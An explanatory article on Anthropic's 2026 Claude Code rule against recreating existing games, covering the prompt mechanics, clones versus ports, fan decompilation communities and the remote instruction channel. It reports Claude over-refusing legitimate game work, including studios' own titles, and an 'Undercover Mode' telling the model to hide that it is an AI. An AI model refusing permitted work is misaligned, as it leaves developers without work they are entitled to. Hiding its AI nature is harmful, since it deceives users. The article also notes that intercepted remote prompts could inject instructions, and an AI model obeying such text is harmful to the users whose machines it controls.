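# Anthropic's revised rule on copying games with Claude Code

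## Claude Code, its instructions, and the ways a game can be copied

In late October 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code, its AI coding agent, not to recreate specific existing video games. Developers soon complained that it was refusing other game work too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* that some of this work was on projects the developers say they have a right to build. Anthropic then revised the rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* (5 November), when asked to copy a game, Claude now offers to build an original one in the same genre.

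Claude Code writes, runs and edits software from instructions in ordinary language. A developer starts it in a project's folder and types what should happen, and Claude Code changes the files itself, so the developer doesn't have to paste in text. Anthropic's glossary for the product distinguishes Claude from Claude Code. Claude is the language model, which takes in and produces text. Claude Code is the "harness" around it, the software that opens files, runs commands, keeps track of the conversation and controls what text reaches the model. Anthropic put the game rule in the instructions that Claude Code sends to one model, Opus 5.5.

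### What happens to a request

Suppose a developer is making a game about a fox who collects gems, and tells Claude Code, "Add a castle where the player reaches new worlds by jumping into paintings." Many players would recognise the idea from *Super Mario 64*, which Nintendo released in 1996.

Before the model responds, Claude Code assembles its input. The system prompt comes first. It is a set of instructions, usually unseen by the user, on how the model should use its tools, behave safely and format its replies. According to Anthropic's description of the agent loop, the input also includes the definitions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request. Claude Code also adds the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions written by developers, and notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions on the same project.

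The model will probably not start writing the castle straight away. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and checking the result. Here the model might first request a search of the project for existing levels. The harness runs the search and returns the results, the model requests two of the files, and the harness adds their contents to the model's context. If the design notes describe a fox, a forest and a gem counter, the castle looks like one borrowed idea in a new game, but if they list the courses of *Super Mario 64* in order, it looks more like part of a copy of that game.

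The model then either requests an action, such as creating a level file and running the game to test it, or replies with a question, a refusal or an offer to do something different. One user request can involve dozens of these rounds, and Claude Code sends the system prompt each time. The model can therefore refuse partway through a job, after opening a file that changes how the request looks.

The user's own explanations are less likely to last. A model can hold only so much text at once, and when a session approaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the older conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. If a developer says in the first message that the studio owns the game, the summary could omit that statement hours later, while the model would still receive the game rule in full. Anthropic advises putting anything that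 must last in CLAUDE.md. Claude Code also loads the opening part of its saved notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the start of each session, so a note there about a refusal would carry over to the next one.

### Why the rule is not a filter

In a post, Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described two sentences in the prompt meant to "steer" Claude away from recreating someone else's game. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reproduces the post but says Anthropic put "filters" in place, a word that suggests software that scans requests for forbidden terms.

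A word filter for *Super Mario 64* would be easy to write but would work badly. It would block a student who asks why Mario's jump feels so good, and it would allow a request for a castle whose paintings lead to other levels, because that request contains no name to match. It would also give the same result every time. An instruction in the system prompt doesn't depend on matching names, and its results can vary, because the model reads it together with the request and the project files, and all of that text influences the reply. Nothing in the harness checks afterwards whether the reply complied.

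In its guide to CLAUDE.md files, which contain instructions that users write, Anthropic calls them "context, not enforced configuration". Settings, by contrast, are enforced by the software whatever the model does. The model follows instructions more consistently when they are precise and less consistently when the file is long. If two instructions contradict each other, it may pick one arbitrarily. This guidance is about CLAUDE.md and not the system prompt, which appears elsewhere in the model's input, but the two are comparable to the extent that both are prose the model has to interpret.

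The system prompt for Anthropic's consumer apps contains a longer rule of the same type. Anthropic publishes that prompt, but not the one for Claude Code. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares two versions of the published prompt. The newer version tells Claude not to draw known characters, and to judge a request by what the finished picture would be, whether or not the request names a character. In the prompt's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic, declines to draw him, and makes a banner with a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the same request and got the axolotl. His trial is weak evidence that Claude used judgement, since the answer was already in the prompt, but it does show that Claude wasn't just searching the request for the word "Sonic".

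A model that relies on judgement may help with a thinly disguised copy, or it may decline work that the rule was meant to allow, which researchers call over-refusal. Anthropic had faced a version of this problem with Claude Code a few months earlier. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on the product, explained why Anthropic had deleted more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. Flat rules, such as one telling Claude to write no comments in code by default, were wrong for some requests. They also clashed with instructions from users and in their project files, leaving the model to work out which to follow. Anthropic replaced the rule on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code, and it measured no loss on its coding tests from the cuts as a whole.

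Three months after that article, the company added a flat rule about games. This rule could conflict with a project's own instructions. A studio's CLAUDE.md might read "rebuild our 1998 game for modern PCs", while the system prompt prohibits recreating a specific existing game. The model then has to decide whether that prohibition covers the studio's rebuild.

### Four things that can stop a request

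Osmani gave Anthropic's usage policy as the reason for the rule. The policy is the published list of what customers may not do with the company's products, and it covers Claude Code by name. On intellectual property, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has one line that bears directly on copied games. Under a heading about illegal activity, it forbids using the products to:

> Infringe, misappropriate, or violate the intellectual property rights of a third party

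The line forbids violating someone's rights but does not specify which projects would do so. It contains nothing about games, cloning or reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions by examining it). This is the current text, which ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, captured on 21 October with an effective date of 12 November. An earlier version was therefore still in force when Anthropic added the game rule and when it revised it.

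Anthropic enforces the policy through a team that monitors use of its products and can warn customers, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. The policy itself does not stop anyone's work, so a person could break it without ever being refused. Anthropic also states in the policy that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation".

Training, by contrast, changes the model itself. A developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it tends to behave in certain ways, and it keeps those tendencies wherever it is used. A model trained to refuse help with building a bomb will usually refuse in Claude Code, in a chat window and in another company's app, whether or not its instructions mention bombs. Training also makes a model respond to its system prompt. Changing a trained habit takes more training, then tests and a new release, so retraining is a slow way to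 correct a mistake about fox games.

The system prompt is narrower and much quicker to change. Anthropic's two sentences applied to Claude Code running Opus 5.5. The company could deliver them from its servers without releasing a new version of the program, and it revised the rule about nine days after the rule first appeared. To the user, though, a refusal that comes from the system prompt can look exactly like one that comes from training, because the model writes the reply in both cases. The model's explanation of its reasons may help, but it is also generated text rather than a record of the cause.

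Automated safeguards are systems, separate from the model doing the work, that inspect requests, replies or actions and can block something the model was willing to do. In Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, a second model reviews most actions before they run and stops those that look risky. Anthropic's cyber safeguards stop requests that resemble hacking, and game developers ran into them in the same weeks. Constantin reported that they had flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review, each for the developer's own game. Constantin treated these as a different kind of block from the refusals to recreate games.

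Osmani's post mentioned the two sentences and no other mechanism behind the game rule. It doesn't support the account in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026), which linked the rule to a safety check that Anthropic had announced for cyber-attacks and took that check to cover intellectual property as well. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to get back to work. Someone whose security testing triggers the cyber safeguards can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted access. The usage policy names a similar programme for the life sciences but none for people who hold the rights to a game. Osmani invited them to send him the cases that Claude had wrongly turned down.

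### Clones, ports and other copies

People can copy a game in several different ways, and news reports about the rule often mixed them up. *Super Mario 64* is a convenient example because fans have copied it in most of these ways. The player steers Mario around a castle and through the worlds behind its paintings, running, jumping and collecting stars.

| Kind | What it is | With *Super Mario 64* |
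|---|---|---|
| Clone, or recreation | A new program that reproduces a specific existing game, under its own name or another | The same castle, courses and moves in new code, perhaps with a fox in Mario's place |
| Genre game | A game that shares a type of play with others without reproducing one of them | *Banjo-Kazooie* (1998), another game of running, jumping and collecting in 3D, with its own characters and worlds |
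| Port | A version of an existing game that runs on another system | The same game on a Windows PC |
| Decompilation | The work of turning a finished program back into readable source code | Code in the C language that does what the cartridge does |
| Mod | A player's alteration or extension of an existing game | Extra courses, or Luigi as a playable character |

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a tool called a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. Stores sell only the translated version. Decompiling a game means working backwards from those instructions to source code that behaves the same way, and much of the work is figuring out what each unnamed piece was for. Fans did this with *Super Mario 64*, and in 2020 the result made possible an unofficial PC port, which other players then modded. The maker of a clone can instead play the original, watch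 recordings of it, and write everything from scratch without ever looking at Nintendo's code.

The first rule allowed genre games and forbade recreations, even under a new name. Parreno's headline adds ports and decompilations, but the wording Parreno quotes doesn't mention those or mods, so the model has to work out whether the rule allows them. A PC port reproduces a specific existing game about as completely as possible, so it probably falls under the ban. A mod that adds one course is harder to classify, because it recreates nothing but is useless without Nintendo's game. Decompilation produces source code for an existing game, but someone may want that code only to study how the camera works.

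Even the difference between a clone and a genre game is a matter of degree. The fox game borrows a single device, the castle with its paintings. If the developer also copied the castle's rooms, the courses behind the paintings and Mario's triple jump, the game would at some point become *Super Mario 64* with different artwork, but the two sentences do not define that point.

The two sentences on games also exempt those that come from "the user's own designs and assets", but Claude has very little evidence of who owns the original. An engineer at Nintendo and a hobbyist could type the same request over similar files. Anthropic addressed a similar doubt about song lyrics in the consumer prompt that Willison examined, where it instructed Claude to rely on what it knows of a work's date rather than on what the user says. The sentences on games contain no guidance on how far to believe a developer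 who claims to own the original.

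## The spread of AI-made game copies before the rule

A rule against copying games would have had little effect in February 2026, judging by one programmer's attempt. James Randall asked Claude to recreate *Thrust*, a 1986 game in which the player flies a ship through caverns against gravity and momentum. In *AI Can't Recreate Thrust (But It Can Help You Understand It)*, Randall (2026) called the result "slop". He got further by using AI to reverse-engineer the original program, which contained the exact arithmetic behind the ship's movement. By October, Claude could do much more with a short request.

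### What Opus 5.5 could build

Simon Willison, the developer who asked Claude for the hedgehog banner, had been trying for months to get AI models to make a good game. In August he had Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, build one about a raccoon heist. Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that it had 3D graphics but "played really poorly". An OpenAI model did better, but its game was dull after the first 90 seconds. In September he was still reassuring an audience that making a game fun was a job for people.

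Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Willison changed his mind while using it on *Battle Drones*, a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer* (1995) in which two armies build bases and fight over territory and resources. Willison (2026) goes through the game's history version by version. He had started it in July with Fable 5, and the first version was recognisable as a strategy game but no fun. In October he told Opus 5.5 to "massively improve this game". Opus added five maps and had an OpenAI image model redraw the vehicles and buildings. The game looked far better but still bored him, so he told Opus to make it "a LOT more fun". Opus spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing the game, and Willison found the result "deeply entertaining".

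*Battle Drones* went through twelve major versions, and Willison read almost none of the code. Programmers call this vibe coding, which means telling a model what to build and judging the result by running it.

Some of his other games took less work. He made *Tree Appreciator*, in which the player looks for three differences between two trees, with a single prompt in the ordinary Claude chat app. *Emberwick* began as a fantasy village to walk around in, and he added hills, a tunnel between two basements and a cave with a sleeping troll with three more requests. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) lists 3D modelling, music and game design as the areas where Opus 5.5 had improved, and considers game design the most important. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could also build a game, but had a weaker sense of fun.

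Willison is describing his own enjoyment of games he made, and he says he hasn't done an exhaustive study. He met several people at a technology gathering that month who reported similar experiences.

*Battle Drones* has its own units and maps, so it is a genre game, which the first rule would have allowed. The improvement Willison valued most matters least for a clone, because the original's designers have already worked out what makes the game fun. Someone copying a game needs 3D models, music and an agent that can keep testing its own work for hours, and Opus 5.5 also offered those.

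It also takes little work to make a copied game look different. Willison published the source code of *Battle Drones* under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Within a day, another developer had released *Panache*, a French version set around 1900, with airships and steam-powered machines. Willison (2026, *Panache*) was delighted and noted that most of the changes were to the game's appearance. The *Panache* developer had permission and the complete source code, both of which people who copy a commercial game usually lack.

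### Four copies and the evidence for each

Fan-made ports of old console games were appearing almost daily by early October, and most relied partly or entirely on AI tools such as Claude, according to TechSpot's *Banjo-Kazooie PC port developer blasts AI vibe coding*. These claims are impressions rather than counts. The projects differ considerably in what their makers copied and in how much outsiders can tell about Claude's role.

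Sony has released *Bloodborne*, a 2015 action game, only on the PlayStation 4. On 7 October a group of fans announced a version for Windows and Linux called *The Hunter's Dream*, with multiplayer and support for keyboard and mouse. Their post said that two people had done much of the work, but GamesRadar+'s *Bloodborne PC port with full multiplayer can't get FromSoftware fans to vibe* reported that the project's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, credits Claude on nearly every part. The credits don't show how much of each part Claude wrote.

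*The Hunter's Dream* is a port, though some fans dispute that. One commenter said it was "not really a native port" and that AI had taken pieces from an existing emulator, a program that imitates a console so its games can run on another machine. Either way, it isn't a clone, because players must supply their own copy of *Bloodborne*.

The port of **Banjo-Tooie**, a Nintendo 64 game, was made by recompilation. A recompilation tool translates the console's processor instructions into code that a PC can run, so nobody has to reconstruct readable source code for the whole game first. VGC's *Banjo-Kazooie PC port ‘decomp’ developer* (2026) describes recompilation as a process that uses AI, but recompilation doesn't require AI. Fans introduced the tool behind this port, N64: Recompiled, in 2024, and the people who used it for the best-known *Zelda* and *Banjo-Kazooie* ports ban AI from their work.

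The creator of the *Banjo-Tooie* port said that AI tools "generated substantial portions of this project's code" and helped with engineering and review, according to GamesRadar+'s *Zelda and Banjo PC port devs slam new vibe-coded Banjo-Tooie recompilation*. The creator doesn't name Claude in the statement as quoted. A rival developer went further, calling the port "entirely AI-generated".

In October a creator posted ArkWeb on GitHub. In the game, Spider-Man swings through Batman's Gotham. It combines *Marvel's Spider-Man Remastered* (2022) with *Batman: Arkham Knight* (2015), which are from different companies. ArkWeb is a mashup, closer to a mod than to a clone or a port, because it joins parts of existing games into something neither company made. In *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games*, Bhutia places it in a wave of similar projects, including Mario in *Elden Ring* and *Minecraft*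 in *Skyrim*. Bhutia writes that many of the developers were using Claude, but does not say whether ArkWeb's creator was.

**Terraria.** The last case would be a clone if the claim is true, but it has the weakest evidence. Someone said they had used Opus 5.5 to rebuild *Terraria*, a 2011 game of digging, building and fighting, in one night. 3DM's *Anthropic调整Claude Code指令 限制复刻特定既有游戏* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Japanese site 4Gamer, repeats the claim without naming the person, so the only evidence is that person's word. Opus spent about one night improving *Battle Drones*, so a playable imitation is believable. But *Terraria* is a big game, and "rebuilt" could mean anything from a small world with a pickaxe and a few enemies to the full game.

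### Developers with unfinished games

Ports depend on games that people have already bought, but a clone can compete with the original, and it does the most harm if it goes on sale first. This worried studios with unfinished games.

3DM reported that Digital Sun, the Spanish studio behind *Moonlighter*, cancelled a public test of a game in development because it feared others would copy it. Although nobody had copied the game, the studio lost the chance to watch players try it before release.

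According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, scammers also demanded money from some developers, threatening to turn their demos into complete games before the developers could finish the originals. The article gives this one sentence and names no victims, so it is unclear how many studios were involved or whether anyone carried out such a threat. The scam can work without a finished clone if the developer believes one is possible, and stories like the overnight *Terraria* made that easier to believe. Tom's Hardware took the game rule to be an attempt to limit the spread of copies, though Anthropic had cited its usage policy.

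Many of these developers sell their games on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, which Valve runs. Valve's advice was that developers can fight AI clones by not "relying on a single mechanic" that is easy to copy, according to a GamesRadar+ headline that appears alongside its article *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games*. The advice makes some sense, because a game with many connected parts takes longer to imitate and is easier to get wrong. But small teams often build a game around one clever idea because they can't afford more, and anyone who plays a demo can see that idea.

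The advice also concerns a different kind of copying from the one Anthropic ruled out. A game that takes a single mechanic and adds its own characters and levels may well be a genre game, like the one about the fox. A developer could lose sales to such a game even if Claude followed the rule perfectly.

### Objections from port makers

The angriest critics of the new ports made ports themselves. DarioSamo, an Argentinian developer, was a lead contributor to *Banjo: Recompiled*, a fan port of *Banjo-Kazooie* that came out in January. His team had said publicly that it wanted to port *Banjo-Tooie* eventually, without AI. When someone else's AI-assisted version appeared, he warned people that his team had nothing to do with it. He also objected that its maker had taken years of human research on the games and the tools and was "throwing AI at it".

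His complaint was partly about manners and credit, but he also had technical objections. *Zelda and Banjo Recompiled Devs Go To War With AI Vibe-Coded 'Slopcomps'* (Gach, 2026) reports that he said the port ignored the existing system for making changes and altered the translated code and memory directly, which would make mods for it very hard to maintain. He added that it contributed nothing to the effort to decompile the game. In a longer thread that TechSpot summarised, he argued that getting a game to start on a PC was already the easy part before tools like Claude existed. He said the difficulty is in fixing what goes wrong afterwards, and that many of the new makers know little about the games they are porting. Critics accused some of them of abandoning buggy ports that ran no better than an emulator.

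The speed of AI-made copies also put pressure on slower teams. In July, the developers of a *Donkey Kong 64* port rejected vibe coding but said they hoped to finish "before our competitor releases their poorly made one", according to GamesRadar+'s *Donkey Kong 64 PC recompilation rejects "AI vibe coding"*.

Human and AI ports were harder to tell apart than some of this suggests. HarbourMasters, a well-known team of fan developers, makes *Ship of Harkinian*, a popular PC port of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*. In September its members admitted that they had used AI for years. Zwiezen (2026) reported in *Team Behind Popular Ocarina Of Time PC Port Admit To Using AI* that when someone asked which version contained no AI-written material, one developer replied "I don't know". Many fans were furious, but they had been playing the port without noticing, which makes it hard to blame bad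 ports on AI alone. DarioSamo's strongest points are about people who publish code they can't repair, and experienced developers who use AI may be able to repair theirs.

In early October, a fan called funky90slion began listing ports made entirely by people in *Non-AI Decomps and Recomps*, because buggy AI versions were overshadowing them. In the introduction, funky90slion says they aren't against AI-assisted projects "done responsibly".

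### What happened at decomp.dev

Fans who decompiled games had a public meeting place, decomp.dev, which tracked their progress on each game. Luke Street, known online as "encounter", created the site in 2024 and ran it. It followed what fans call matching decompilation, in which the reconstructed source code must compile into exactly the same program as the original. A progress bar for each game helped keep volunteers going through work that could take years.

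Matching decompilation is slow for people but suits a coding agent unusually well. The agent can write code, compile it, compare the result with the original and try again until the two match, without anyone having to judge whether the answer is right. Volunteers also find a project's progress bar less rewarding when a model can fill it in a few days.

In mid-October Street announced that he was winding the site down. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, attributed the closure to AI having made decompilation too easy. Street himself objected to what people did once it was easy. He complained about "low-effort AI slop" and about people forking existing projects, which means copying the public code to start a separate version, as Adam (2026) reported in *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren*. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is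 closing* (2026) quotes him on "bad actors" who were abusing the open code in "increasingly troublesome ways". The volunteers had published their code so that others could join in, but strangers could now feed it to an agent and release a port without speaking to them.

Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* describes the closure as the end of decomp.dev's public index of projects, although some headlines made it sound total. Other groups also stopped, and by 8 November some decompilation communities had given up altogether, according to McClure (2026) in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*.

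### Fans who welcomed the ports

Many players were pleased to have the games. GAMINGbible's *Bloodborne is finally fully playable on PC* (2026) praised the modding community for doing what Sony wouldn't. A good port can run at higher resolutions and frame rates than the console version and support mods, so it offers something even to people who own the original.

The best first-hand description of this enthusiasm dates from mid-November, after Anthropic introduced and revised the rule. Nintendo had just released a new *Ocarina of Time* for its Switch 2 console, and within days fans were working on at least seven competing PC recompilations. More than 20,000 people had joined the chat group for one of them, Hookshot. Fenlon (2026), in *Ocarina of Time just proved every Nintendo game is a PC game*, found that the game didn't always run smoothly in busy places, even on a powerful computer, but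 thought most players wouldn't notice the remaining faults.

Fenlon also watched a live stream by Frizti, who leads work on a modified Switch emulator. Frizti told viewers he was against AI and would switch it off for good if he could, while his Claude agents worked on the emulator in the background. He liked using an AI company's product to take control away from a game company, and someone in the chat called it the first good use of AI on record.

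Preservationists argue, less combatively, that consoles wear out, new ones often can't run old games, and publishers don't reissue everything. Bhutia cites an estimate that about 87 per cent of games released before 2010 are "critically endangered". Decompiling a single game used to take a small group of volunteers years, so they could decompile only a few. Bhutia reports that some people welcomed AI for this reason.

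The preservation argument is strongest for a neglected game on a discontinued console. It does little to justify copying the new *Ocarina of Time*, which Nintendo had only just put on sale. *Bloodborne* falls in between, since it is still tied to a console from 2013, but *The Hunter's Dream* won't run without a copy of the original. Preservation also depends on upkeep. If nobody understands a port's code well enough to repair it, a change to Windows could make the game playable only on its old console again.

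## The first rule, late October 2026: wording, delivery and stated reason

Anthropic added the first rule without announcing it, and most people learned of it from a screenshot. A YouTuber known as Chasm posted it on X on 30 October. It showed a Claude Code configuration file with two sentences about games, which Chasm said had arrived around 27 October. The post had passed 1.2 million views by that evening, according to *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* (2026), an article on the privacy and VPN site VPNLab.io. Addy Osmani replied to Chasm the same day and confirmed that Anthropic had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt on Opus 5.5.

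Chasm estimated that the rule arrived on 27 October. Constantin reported that a developer of digital board wargames gave the same date in a GitHub complaint, but the developer filed it on 30 October, when Chasm's post was already spreading, and may have taken the date from the post. Blake (2026) writes in *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* that someone first spotted the rule on 27 October, apparently confusing the day it arrived with the day Chasm published it.

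The exact wording also comes from Chasm, because Osmani described the sentences without quoting them. But his description closely matches the screenshot, listing the same three kinds of permitted game in the same order, so there is little reason to doubt the text.

Some news outlets were slow to treat the rule as confirmed. On 31 October Tom's Hardware still described it as alleged. A day later Constantin cited that article as evidence that there was no official statement, and added that Anthropic had not announced a change. Takahashi (2026) had an equally cautious headline, *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude*, although the article quoted Osmani's post and reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had referred the trade site Game Developer to it. The company was therefore standing behind what Osmani had written on his own account. On 2 November Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms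 new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported the post as confirmation.

### What the two sentences allow

The first sentence lists what Claude should make, starting with "Do build original games, games in a genre" and then adding "games from the user's own designs and assets".

The rule therefore allowed genre games from the start. The later change, which Tom's Hardware reported on 5 November, was that Claude would now offer to build original games in the requested genre.

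Players often describe a genre by naming a game. Roguelikes are named after *Rogue* (1980), and a "Soulslike" is a game like *Dark Souls*. A developer who asks for one of these has used all or part of an existing game's title without wanting a copy. Takahashi gives the example of a "match-3 game like Candy Crush". Match-3 is a puzzle genre in which the player lines up three matching pieces, and under the first sentence Claude should build one. A user who adds "like Candy Crush" could want only bright colours and short levels, or could want the same candies on the same boards.

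A request can also describe a well-known game without naming it. Blake imagines a user who asks for a fantasy adventure seen from above, with puzzles, a silent hero and a sword that gathers elemental powers. Blake considers this the core of such a game and thinks the real test is whether Claude can catch requests like it. But the description would also fit a new game with its own map, puzzles and story, and if Claude builds that, it has followed the rule, even if the sword is familiar. The request alone doesn't show whether the result will be a copy, so Claude may have to judge the game as it takes shape.

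The third permitted kind covers games made from the user's own designs and assets (the pictures, 3D models, sounds and other material that a game displays or plays). The phrase works well for someone who brings sketches and a folder of music. But for a studio rebuilding its own old game, the two sentences conflict, and neither has priority.

### What they forbid

The second sentence begins "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". The ban applies to a recreation "even if it is renamed or called original".

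The first excuse is a new title, but a copy of *Super Mario 64* called *Fox Castle* is still a recreation. Leong says the instruction also covers altered metadata (the descriptive information attached to files), but only the name and the claim of originality appear in the quoted text.

That claim is the second excuse, and it causes more difficulty. The first sentence permits original games, and the second is a reminder that a game isn't necessarily original just because the user says it is. This is sensible when the user is lying, but a developer whose own game happens to resemble a famous one can't clear up the misunderstanding by telling the truth. The sentence doesn't specify what other evidence Claude should accept.

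The text doesn't mention permission from a rights holder. Suppose a publisher hires a contractor to rebuild one of its old games for phones. The designs belong to the publisher, so the contractor can't easily rely on the first sentence, and the second sentence forbids recreations even if the owner has agreed to them. Open licences have the same problem. The French game *Panache* kept most of Simon Willison's *Battle Drones* and changed its appearance, as Willison's licence allowed. Read literally, the second sentence could have stopped Claude Code from making *Panache*.

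The phrase "specific existing game" also covers games that nobody owns, such as chess, and common beginner programming exercises, such as *Snake*. Claude would probably help with both, since it interprets instructions in context and few people would call a chess program a copy of someone's work. But the sentence has no exception for old games or exercises, so this depends on Claude's judgment.

Unfinished games raise the opposite problem. Takahashi describes the rule as an attempt to stop people remaking "popular or upcoming games", but an upcoming game may not count as an existing one. Even if a studio has released a public demo, the finished game that a scammer threatens to build from it doesn't exist yet. Claude is also unlikely to recognise a small studio's game that appeared after its training, unless the project files identify it. The studios most afraid of being copied in October may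 therefore have gained the least protection.

Both sentences are about what Claude should build. Someone who wants a bug fixed in a nearly finished clone needs only a small part of one built, so Claude could reasonably either help or refuse. A port is closer to a full recreation. GamesRadar+ inferred that the rule should, "in theory", stop AI-made ports and recompilations, and mentioned projects based on *Mario Kart Wii* and *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, but added that people might find a way around the restriction. It is reasonable to read "recreation" as including ports, though Osmani didn't mention them.

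The two sentences also left open what Claude should do after declining. It could stop there, ask who owns the game, or suggest something similar that the first sentence allows, so a developer might get a different response each time. The revised rule later addressed this by having Claude offer an original game.

### The channel behind the rule

Claude Code downloads settings called feature flags from Anthropic's servers and keeps a local copy. Feature flags let a company change how a program behaves on everyone's computer without sending out an update. Many flags only turn something on or off, but the one that carried the game rule, "tengu_heron_brook", holds text that Claude Code inserts into the system prompt.

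A developer found this channel in May, five months before the game rule. In *Tell HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, matheusmoreira (2026) says they often edited the system prompt in their own copy of Claude Code to make it work better. After each update, they had Claude take the new version apart and look for troublesome instructions. In version 2.1.150, they discovered that Anthropic could now add instructions remotely. Earlier versions had a place for such text, but it was always empty. The new version fetched text when it started and checked for changes every 60 seconds.

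The changelog, Anthropic's list of what is new in each version, described the update as internal improvements with "no user-facing changes". matheusmoreira called that "quite the understatement" and found the discovery alarming because the model receiving the text can run commands on the user's computer. According to VPNLab.io, another researcher then showed that an attacker who intercepted the connection could substitute their own instructions.

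Developers raised the matter with Anthropic in GitHub thread 62061. An employee replied that the company sometimes tests changes to the system prompt on some of its users. VPNLab.io quotes the employee as saying that this lets Anthropic "evaluate how a change impacts quality before fully rolling it out". Software companies routinely run tests like this, and Anthropic has a good reason to do so, because a new line in a system prompt can have effects that nobody predicted and it is better to discover them before the change reaches all users.

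Toni Antunovic, who works on a rival kind of tool that checks code on the user's own machine, saw a different risk. In *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel*, a post written that week, Antunovic worried that Anthropic could change how Claude Code behaves in the middle of a team's work, without a new version or a changelog entry. Teams that run Claude Code automatically, with nobody watching each step, would be the least likely to notice. The post doesn't treat the channel as a security flaw in the usual sense.

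Something similar happened in July. Users of Opus 5, an earlier Claude model, found an instruction in their system prompt not to start sub-agents unless the user asked. A sub-agent is a helper that the main agent assigns part of a job, such as searching a large project while the main agent continues writing code. Some developers had built automated work around these helpers and had written in their project settings that Claude must use them, but Claude followed the new instruction instead.

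Developers filed several reports on GitHub, including one numbered 80988. VPNLab.io writes that the developers described broken automation and hours lost before they found the cause. It also mentions a 29 October comment that the line was no longer in the latest releases. Chasm estimates that the game rule had arrived two days before that comment.

The July trouble also weakens part of Antunovic's advice, which was to keep a team's rules in its own CLAUDE.md file, where a remote update "cannot" overwrite them. The files did stay the same, but the model received two conflicting instructions and followed Anthropic's. A studio that wrote "we own this game" in its project file in October couldn't be sure of a better result.

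The game rule doesn't quite match the employee's description of the channel. Anthropic would usually test a prompt change to see whether it makes Claude's work better or worse, whereas Osmani presented the game rule as a way to uphold company policy. He did say that Anthropic would "continue to iterate", so the rule may have been both a policy and a trial. VPNLab.io looked for the text in one of its own installations on 30 October and didn't find it. Anthropic may have sent the rule to only some users, or the installation may have been using a model other than Opus 5.5, to which the rule was limited. The site doesn't report which model it was using.

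### Complaints about secrecy

Chasm's screenshot revived the argument that started in May over what Anthropic should tell people when it changes Claude Code's instructions. Text that comes from a server isn't part of any version of the program, so it has no natural place in the changelog, and Constantin found no mention of the game rule there. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt either, so a developer who got a puzzling refusal had no official page to consult.

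VPNLab.io concluded that, if the screenshot was accurate, Anthropic had changed what its agent would build "without telling anyone". Osmani replied too late to be included in that article. His reply partly addresses the criticism, because he confirmed the change and gave a reason on the day the text became public. But he did so only after a user had found it, and nothing suggests that Anthropic planned to tell customers if Chasm had not posted.

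The company had also given users some reason to be suspicious. In March it accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Antunovic writes that the leak revealed an "Undercover Mode" that instructed the model not to identify itself as an AI. Then a Reddit user discovered that since April, Claude Code had been checking whether people using a proxy (a relay that can hide where a connection comes from) were in China or linked to a Chinese AI lab. It passed on the answer through barely noticeable changes to the system prompt. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reported that Anthropic decided to remove the feature after an outcry.

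That feature sent hidden information about users to Anthropic, while the game rule was an ordinary instruction that affected what Claude would build. In both cases, people learned what was in the system prompt by inspecting the software.

A ban on a whole type of project matters more than Anthropic's frequent prompt adjustments, because it can decide whether a paying customer finishes a job. Anthropic had some reason not to announce it, since few customers would read a notice about every changed line, but the July reports had already shown how much time people lose when they don't know that an instruction has changed. Keeping the rule quiet also offered little protection against copying, because GitHub users had already persuaded Claude Code to quote text from this channel by asking about it.

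### Whether users could opt out

Chasm wrote that there was no setting to turn the game rule off, and Blake repeated this as fact. VPNLab.io disagreed, pointing out that the Anthropic employee in the GitHub thread had told users they could opt out of experiments with the system prompt.

Both statements may be accurate. The employee was talking about experiments in general, while Chasm was talking about one rule and may have meant that it had no switch of its own. If Anthropic was delivering the game rule as an experiment, opting out of experiments should have stopped it. If the company considered the rule settled policy, it could have put the same two sentences into the part of the prompt that comes with the program. Osmani's post doesn't address the question.

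Opting out would have been a poor solution for a studio with a legitimate project, because it also turns off unrelated functions, including automatic updates. VPNLab.io adds that opting out leaves the usage policy in force, along with any checks that Anthropic runs on its own servers.

### Osmani's reason and the guesses about lawsuits

Osmani gave one reason for the rule. Anthropic wanted to steer Claude away from recreating "someone else's specific game", he wrote, "because using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy". IP stands for intellectual property, which includes copyright.

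The rule itself does not include the words "someone else's". Osmani's explanation leaves a studio free to recreate its own game, and he asked developers to contact him if Claude turned down "something that's yours". But Claude received only the rule's two sentences, which forbid recreating a specific existing game regardless of who owns it. An engineer who had read Osmani's post could reasonably expect help that Claude, following its instructions, might refuse.

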